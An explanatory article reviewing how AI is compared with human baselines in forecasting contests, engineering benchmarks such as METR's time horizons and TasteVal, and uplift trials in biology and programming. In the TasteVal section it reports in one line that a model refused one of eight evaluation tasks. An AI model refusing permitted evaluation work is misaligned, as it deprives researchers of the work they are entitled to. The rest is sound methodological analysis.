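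As Dominus acknowledges, none of this contradicts the claim of parity, because two forecasters can be equally accurate whether or not either beats the market. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the more recent price is the right standard because systems on the main leaderboard can use tools. It had also disclosed that seeing the price gives models an advantage, and it publishes a ranking that excludes models with access to it. In its July announcement, the institute conceded that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that its results fit parity better than an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

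Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only equalled the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions, and says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the test was a backtest that began in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve has made little more than a dozen scheduled decisions since then, all on one topic.

### The Metaculus contests

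The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the adjustment by giving people and AI the same questions. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 AI systems, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals and combined each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the best ten of 173 bots by their results on questions that the professionals had not answered, so the selection did not inflate the bot team's score.

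The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero would be a tie, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −1.25 if they gave the actual outcome a 79% probability and the professionals gave it 80%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41.

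When forecasters are compared individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. But the ranking uses total points, which penalises missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the professionals, yet came 15th because it answered only 71 questions. Its average is uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35, and the questions it missed may have been harder. The leading bot also combined several runs, so it was not quite an individual forecaster.

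The result also depends on the size of the AI team. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, so comparing one bot with ten people would have widened the human lead by more than three points. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse. Averaging forecasts guarantees a team a better score than its average member's, but this helps little if most members are weak.

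The most recent report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals (P = 0.935), while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four professionals ranked above every bot, down from nine in the spring. The P value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the summer contest alone is weak evidence of a tie. Averaging the spring and summer results, weighted by precision, gives the professionals a lead of about one point, with a margin of error of about three. A gap as large as the one in 2025 is no longer plausible, but either side could have a small lead.

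### What the two contests show together

The table compares the July claim with the spring contest.

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Different for people and AI | The same 99 |
| Date of forecasts | 2024 for people, later for AI | The same season |
| Human side | Median of 39 superforecasters | Combined forecast of ten professionals |
| AI side | One system, sometimes an ensemble | Combined forecast of ten bots |
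| How the AI was chosen | By its rank on the questions in the comparison | By results on other questions |
| Main weakness | Relies on the difficulty adjustment | Few questions |

Metaculus has the better design, and its result doesn't depend on how the institute links 2024 to 2026. ForecastBench covers far more questions and a different group of experts. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters, so the spring and summer contests can't settle the dispute about that group. Neither design shows that AI is ahead, but because they have different flaws and give similar results, together they are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as groups of top human forecasters, at least on questions resolved within a few months.

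Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring cup and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that enter bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Only two of the ten best people in the spring cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup.

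There is much less evidence on forecasts of the distant future. ForecastBench has included a question on whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and a forecaster who says no may not get a score until then.

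## Comparing programmers and research engineers

The time limit matters more in engineering tests than in forecasting tests because writing a program or running a machine-learning experiment can take hours or weeks, while a forecast is a single number.

### How a time limit can decide the winner

RE-Bench, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. One is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts, and gave the same tasks to AI agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

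| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high |

A study of the same people, models and tasks would have reported a large AI lead if it had limited them to two hours, and a large human lead if it had allowed 32 hours. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time. People probably spent much of the first two hours reading the code.

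Each person stopped after eight hours, so the human result at 32 hours is the best of four attempts. Part of the human lead at 32 hours comes from picking the best of several attempts, as in the programming contests. The human result at eight hours doesn't have this problem because it comes from single attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, add that the experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

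The human lead at eight hours has since disappeared. METR still uses five of the RE-Bench tasks and counts an AI run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in every run on one task but in at most half of its runs on the other four. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded in every run on three of those four and in 86% of runs on the fourth. The tasks are public, so Opus 4.6 could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

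Recent models also make better use of long time limits. In *TasteVal*, each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Older models such as o1 rarely improved much on their first working solution, but 21% of GPT-5 runs and 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs still produced a better solution after 30 hours. Reporting scores at several time limits shows whether one side is still improving when the test ends.

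### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon avoids choosing a single deadline by measuring a task's difficulty in human working time. METR first pays people to complete the tasks and records how long they take. In the original work, Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people between one second and 30 hours. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average did the longer tasks. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no recorded time.

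Each AI agent then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from 100% to 0% in an S shape, to the agent's success rates. If t is the human time for a task, the chance p that the agent succeeds is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

For each agent, the fit gives the horizon h, which is the task length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These values are realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%.

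A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, there were about a third that it solved on every attempt, another third that it never solved, and the rest it solved sometimes.

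### Whose hours the horizon counts

The formula depends only on the ratio t/h, so any error that doubles all the human times also doubles the horizon. The table shows how the horizon would change if METR had measured the human times differently. The figure for failed attempts comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The others come from METR's publications, including a list of caveats from January (METR, 2026).

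| METR's choice | Alternative | Change in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time contractors who are new to the code | Time the people who maintain it | 5 to 18 times shorter on METR's own code; probably less on tasks that need little background |
| Use only successful attempts | Take failed attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |
| Take the geometric mean of several times | Take the ordinary average | Up to about 25% longer |
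| Treat the human times as exact | Correct for random error in them | Perhaps 30% shorter for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Hire skilled professionals | Hire top engineers, such as those at AI companies | Shorter, by an unknown amount |

The first row has the largest effect. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared its maintainers' times with contractors' times. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Only four problems have times for both groups. On the one with the smallest ratio of contractor to maintainer time, the contractor's work still needed changes before anyone could use it, so the true ratio may be higher.

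Suppose that contractors take five times as long as maintainers, and that an AI system has a horizon of ten hours based on the contractors' times. Based on the maintainers' times, its horizon is only two hours. A job that takes a company's own engineers ten hours would take a contractor 50 hours. With β equal to 1, the system would therefore succeed on only 1/(1 + 50/10), or 17%, of such jobs, rather than the half that the company might expect from a ten-hour horizon.

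Dividing METR's published horizons by five would overcorrect, however, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background. METR still thinks its human times are probably too long for experts who know the work, and compares its contractors to new hires. On METR's own code, the AI agents' success fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The maintainers' quickest job, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes and took a contractor an hour and a half. Three models failed to complete it in about 30 runs.

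Using only successful attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the contractors finish a task in two hours and the other half give up after six. METR would record a length of two hours, although a typical contractor needs longer. An AI system that solves the task then gets credit for only two hours of work. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom. The pay also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to other tasks.

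Those failures matter a lot if a reader uses the horizon to compare AI directly with people. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the contractors, the human horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, an AI system with a two-hour horizon would already be ahead of these people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Claude had basically caught up with METR's contractors. But if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's success rate would cross theirs at only 35.9 minutes. When two curves have similar slopes, a small change to one can move the crossing point almost anywhere, so readers can conclude little from it until METR has better human data.

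The geometric mean has a smaller effect. If two people take one hour and four hours, their geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better.

Random error in the human times lengthens the horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are often ones where the person happened to be slow, so their true lengths tend to be shorter than recorded. A model that solves these tasks is credited with more human work than they require.

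### Errors in level and errors in growth

Even a large error in the horizon can leave its growth rate unchanged. If every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is also five times too long, so the doubling time stays the same and only the dates shift. A fivefold difference is about 2.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach a given horizon in maintainers' hours about nine months after reaching it in contractors' hours.

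An error in the growth rate affects forecasts much more than an error in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, AI would reach one working month, or 167 hours, 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

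A bias in the human times that changes with task length distorts the growth rate. Suppose contractors take twice as long as maintainers on one-hour tasks and five times as long on 16-hour tasks, as timed by the contractors. If the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 over 16 months, it doubles every four months. In maintainers' hours, it rises only from 0.5 to 3.2, so it doubles about every six months.

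The evidence so far suggests that the growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler changed the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested bias is that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and growth would look slower than it is. Most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so a consistent error in the estimates could create or hide a recent acceleration.

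The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time since 2019 barely changed.

Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not mean equal increases in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

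### The latest horizons

By early 2026, the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that their horizons had become hard to measure. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

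METR shows how much the 12-hour figure depends on the analysis. It falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the public tasks, and to nine hours if Opus 4.6 is treated as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that would be a better performance. The drop to nine hours occurs because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only with a flatter curve, which takes longer to fall to 50%. Several other reasonable curves also gave shorter horizons, by up to 35%.

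METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This progress is real even if the human times are off by a factor of two. The week could then be two and a half days or two weeks, but either is far longer than the two hours or so that leading models managed in 2025.

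The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and people still do better than AI on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR gives other reasons to be cautious about applying horizons to jobs. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A 50% success rate is also far too low for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, and METR says some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more.

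### Code that passes the tests

METR's horizon tasks are scored automatically, as are most programming benchmarks. Human programmers usually also have to satisfy a colleague, who may reject working code because it is hard to read or breaks something else. METR (2026) studied this difference using SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public software projects.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They were not told who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval counts as reaching half the human level.

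After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

Without the human changes for comparison, the gap would have been 35 points, because readers would have blamed AI for rejections that good human work also receives. The correction is uncertain, because with 47 human changes, the margin of error on their 68% approval rate is about 13 points either way. METR left that margin out of its intervals. If the true rate were 81%, a model with 34% approval would be at 42% of the human level instead of 50%.

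METR doesn't claim the comparison is fair. The human changes had already been through review, where the programmers could revise them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the old changes. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The result shows that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean a project could use 60% of a model's work as it stands. METR suggests this makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed experienced developers in its 2025 trial. Newer models may do better, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems.

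Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular solution, so a different but correct solution can fail. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a good change for only one of those problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but in this sample the tests passed bad code far more often than they rejected good code.

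The reviewer's knowledge of the project matters too. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to problems in METR's own code, the maintainers' scores correlated 88% to 91% with one another, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Outside graders will therefore add a lot of noise to a study, even if they are good programmers.

### *TasteVal*: a stronger design

*TasteVal* avoids several of these problems by separating skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. The person or model describes an experiment, and a coding agent writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person. Both sides get 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The final score comes from test data that neither side can see.

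The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and they were paid for their preparation time. The main measure compares how much computing the model and the best human attempt need to reach the same score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached that score in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the ratio on the other seven is almost the same, at 2.25. The design favours people by comparing the best human attempt with the model's average over six runs per task. A run by Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, so a comparison at equal cost would probably give the model a larger lead.

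The main weakness is the small number of human attempts. If each of the 24 experts took one task, there were three attempts per task on average, which puts the baseline at about the 75th percentile of such experts. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but apparently not in which experts took part. A stronger expert who reached the same scores with less than half the computing would eliminate the lead. Using ten experts per task would raise the baseline to about the 91st percentile and show how much experts differ.

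The efficiency measure can also exaggerate differences. It counts the side with the lower final score as having used all 40 hours, even if that side found its best solution earlier. Suppose an expert finds a solution after 25 hours and fails to improve on it, while a model reaches the same score after 20 hours and goes on to beat it. The measure gives 40/20, or 2, although the model reached that score only 1.25 times as fast. The rule favours whichever side has the higher final score, so it exaggerates human leads too. Comparing when each side first reached the lower final score would show how much of the 2.3 depends on this rule.

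The comparison between the newest models and people is also partly indirect. The researchers compare these models with Opus 5.0, compare Opus 5.0 with the experts, and multiply the two ratios. They do this because a direct comparison gives a model that beats the experts' best score early no credit for how far it exceeds that score. Each step adds some error, as with ForecastBench's links between years.

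Working through a coding agent may suit models better than people. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code, but the researchers did not run the same test with the experts, who may be used to spotting problems in their own code and data. Letting some experts run their own experiments would show whether working through an agent holds them back.

The speed of progress also depends on the measure. Efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The first figure is needed to estimate how quickly AI could save computing time, while the second is more relevant to how good its solutions are.

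The tasks also have a clear score that people and AI can check as they work, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant. The human baseline also still came from experts who could see their scores and would probably have done worse without them, so 0.54 is a lower bound. Nobody has yet tested people and AI side by side on the versions without a score.

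## Measuring uplift against people without AI

Uplift is the improvement that people get from having AI. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with ordinary resources, then compare the two groups' results. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill and motivation between the groups. The people without AI, called the control group, are the human baseline, so anything that holds them back makes AI look more helpful.

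### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Suppose 5 of 100 people complete a task without AI and 15 of 100 complete it with AI. The uplift is ten percentage points, or threefold. If the researchers had given the group without AI a good textbook and ten of them had succeeded, the uplift would have been five points, or 1.5-fold. A weaker control group increases the ratio much more than the difference. If only two people in that group had succeeded, the uplift would have been 13 points, or 7.5-fold.

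Some studies report an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of success divided by the other's. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 45% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 95% | 10 points | 1.1 | 3.4 |

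When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of success rates, so a reader who mistakes the first for the second will overestimate the uplift. The ratio of success rates also has a ceiling. If half of the controls succeed, AI can at most double the success rate.

Ratios are also imprecise when few controls succeed. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval around the threefold uplift runs from about 1.1 to 7.9. Studies should therefore report both success rates and the number of people in each group alongside any ratio.

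### Choosing controls and keeping them away from AI

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports problems described by 16 researchers who had run such studies. Some had limited their control groups to basic internet search, while others had let them consult human experts. The right choice depends on what AI would replace, so a company whose staff already use a chatbot needs a control group that has that chatbot.

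Training can bias the result too. If only the AI group attends a course that also teaches people to plan their work, part of the measured uplift comes from the planning. Giving both groups the course solves this problem. But people who have barely used AI may gain little from using it even after a short course, and one researcher expected that the same novices might succeed after six months of practice. A trial measures uplift for people as experienced with AI as its participants, and future users may be more experienced.

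People in the control group may also use AI secretly, which makes the uplift look smaller. If 20% of the controls in the first example do so and gain the full benefit, the control group's success rate rises from 5% to 7%. The measured uplift then falls from ten percentage points to eight, or from threefold to 2.1-fold. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest blocking AI websites, lending out restricted laptops, and letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty.

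Participants nearly always know whether they have AI. People in the control group who are disappointed not to have it may not try as hard, which would inflate the measured uplift. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which group produced each piece of work.

### Two studies of novices in biology

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology and reached very different conclusions. The research organisation Active Site ran one in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures. This trial is separate from Epoch AI's tests by Hong, Burnham and Bye. The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the other study on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology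 Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, of whom 47 had technical backgrounds and could program |
| Duration | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Assignment | At random to one group for the whole trial | 47 people had one condition each, at random; ten alternated between the two |
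| What controls could use | The internet, with AI blocked; they could read forums but not post | The internet, with AI search summaries turned off |
| Outcome | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on written questions and coding tasks |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Reported uplift (95% interval) | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

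### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues guarded against bias unusually well. All 153 participants took the same four-hour course in using AI before random assignment. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. In an exit survey, only four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The trial's main weakness was a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that few people in either group succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and superforecasters expected these rates to be 12% and 27%. In fact, five people without AI and four with it completed all three core tasks.

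The controls had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the controls' rate, for a statistically significant result. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. The trial is good evidence against the large uplift that many experts expected, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

One of the core tasks is more informative because more people completed it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls (P = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

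Twenty-five people did not attend regularly, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the controls. Leaving them out widened the gap from 13.5 to 17.2 points and made it statistically significant. But people may drop out because of the group they are in. The uplift looks too large if struggling AI users leave, because those who stay are unusually capable, and too small if struggling controls leave. The similar numbers of dropouts are reassuring, but the result for all 153 people is safer because it preserves the random assignment.

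Running several tests also makes a false positive more likely. Hong and colleagues tested the main outcome and four single tasks without correcting for this. If AI had no effect and the five tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a P value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testing the regular attenders separately raises that chance further. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too strict because each task reflects a different skill. That is reasonable for someone who cared about one particular task from the start, but not for someone who picks the best of several results afterwards. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit. Two-sided tests would roughly double the P values, to about 0.12 and 0.05.

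To make better use of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but the steps were not independent, because anyone who never started a task missed every step in it. Still, both analyses suggest a modest benefit, although they designed the combined model after seeing the results.

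### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it. Assuming a control rate of exactly 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, and even the lower end is a large improvement.

For two of the tests, which uplift looks larger depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. On a virology test, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, which is 5.4-fold or 23 percentage points. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, which is about fourfold or 31 points.

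Most of the tests depend on very few people. The ten participants without a technical background did six of the eight sets of tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating makes the comparison more precise because each person serves as their own control. But what they learned from AI on one task could have helped them on the next task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. Zhang and colleagues also could not rule out that people working without AI used it outside the study's platform. Participants had little reason to cheat, though, because most were on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. Without a bonus, people working without AI also had little reason to persist with a hard question.

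On the longest task, controls scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given both groups a published paper with much of the relevant information. If so, a large part of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from help with finding information, and it would have been smaller if the controls had had more support. Only about 15 people did the longest task, so the result could also be due to chance. Nobody in either group scored any points on one of the coding tasks, so that task couldn't show any uplift.

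Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to 90 minutes on some tests, including the one in virology. Extra time can't explain the novices' whole improvement, because novices without AI had the same time limit and got only 5% right. But the experts, who got 22% right, might have scored higher with as much time.

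### Why the conclusions differ so much

The two studies measured different abilities. On a written test, a novice can copy an answer from AI without understanding it. AI models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, novices with AI 25%, and experts 33%. In the laboratory, people had to do the work themselves, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

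The Active Site trial also had a much stricter main outcome, because a participant had to succeed at three tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each task from 40% to 50%, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, an odds ratio of about two. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The main result could therefore easily be "no significant difference" even if AI usefully improved success at each task.

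Ratios make the two studies' results look further apart than differences do. On the laboratory task that most people completed, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, or 1.25-fold. In the computer study, it raised average accuracy by a little over 12 points, or 4.16-fold. The laboratory controls succeeded 55% of the time, so no form of help could have raised their success rate more than about 1.8-fold. The similar point gains don't show that AI helped equally in both settings, because the laboratory gain is much less certain and comes from the task with the clearest result.

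There is therefore strong evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but only weak evidence that it helps them do laboratory work. Both studies mainly tested models from the first half of 2025, so neither measures the uplift from today's much stronger ones. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and its AI group got access to GPT-5 near the end. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), counts four new leading models released while it ran. The same co-author warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for people, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

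### METR's trial of experienced programmers

People's own impressions of how much AI helps them are no substitute for a control group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

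| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

With AI, a task that would otherwise have taken an hour took about 71 minutes, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 48. The interval rules out the speed-up they had forecast, but its lower end is close to zero, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

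Becker and colleagues checked several other explanations. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, partly because the tasks that allowed it were, by chance, slightly harder. Adjusting for the programmers' forecasts of difficulty reduced the slowdown to 19%. Screen recordings showed that programmers used AI on only three of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. They also chose not to use it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% measures the effect of having access to AI, and the effect of using it may have been larger.

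The controls were unusually strong because each was an expert on the code. Becker and colleagues think this expertise and the size and age of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They cite a trial by Peng and colleagues in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a simple web server. Both results may be right, because AI helps more when someone starts from nothing than when they already know where the problem is. A trial is more useful to an employer if its controls resemble the employer's own staff.

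### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now appeared to save time. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable.

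By then, many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial understates the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. AI would save 21.5% of the time across all 100 tasks, but the trial would measure a saving of only 5% if the programmer submitted just the 70. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks submitted.

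Several other problems affected the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide a benefit of AI. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

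Nobody knows how large the hidden benefit was. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), uses deliberately high guesses for the missing tasks and programmers and gets a speed-up of about 20%. That figure is only illustrative because it depends on those guesses. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much.

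METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop programmers from holding tasks back, although the tasks would no longer come from their own work. METR could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Programmers would then hold back fewer tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

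### What official evaluators recommend

Official evaluators do not yet have a detailed common standard for uplift studies. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models. The guide explicitly leaves out uplift studies and refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers designing, running and documenting evaluations.

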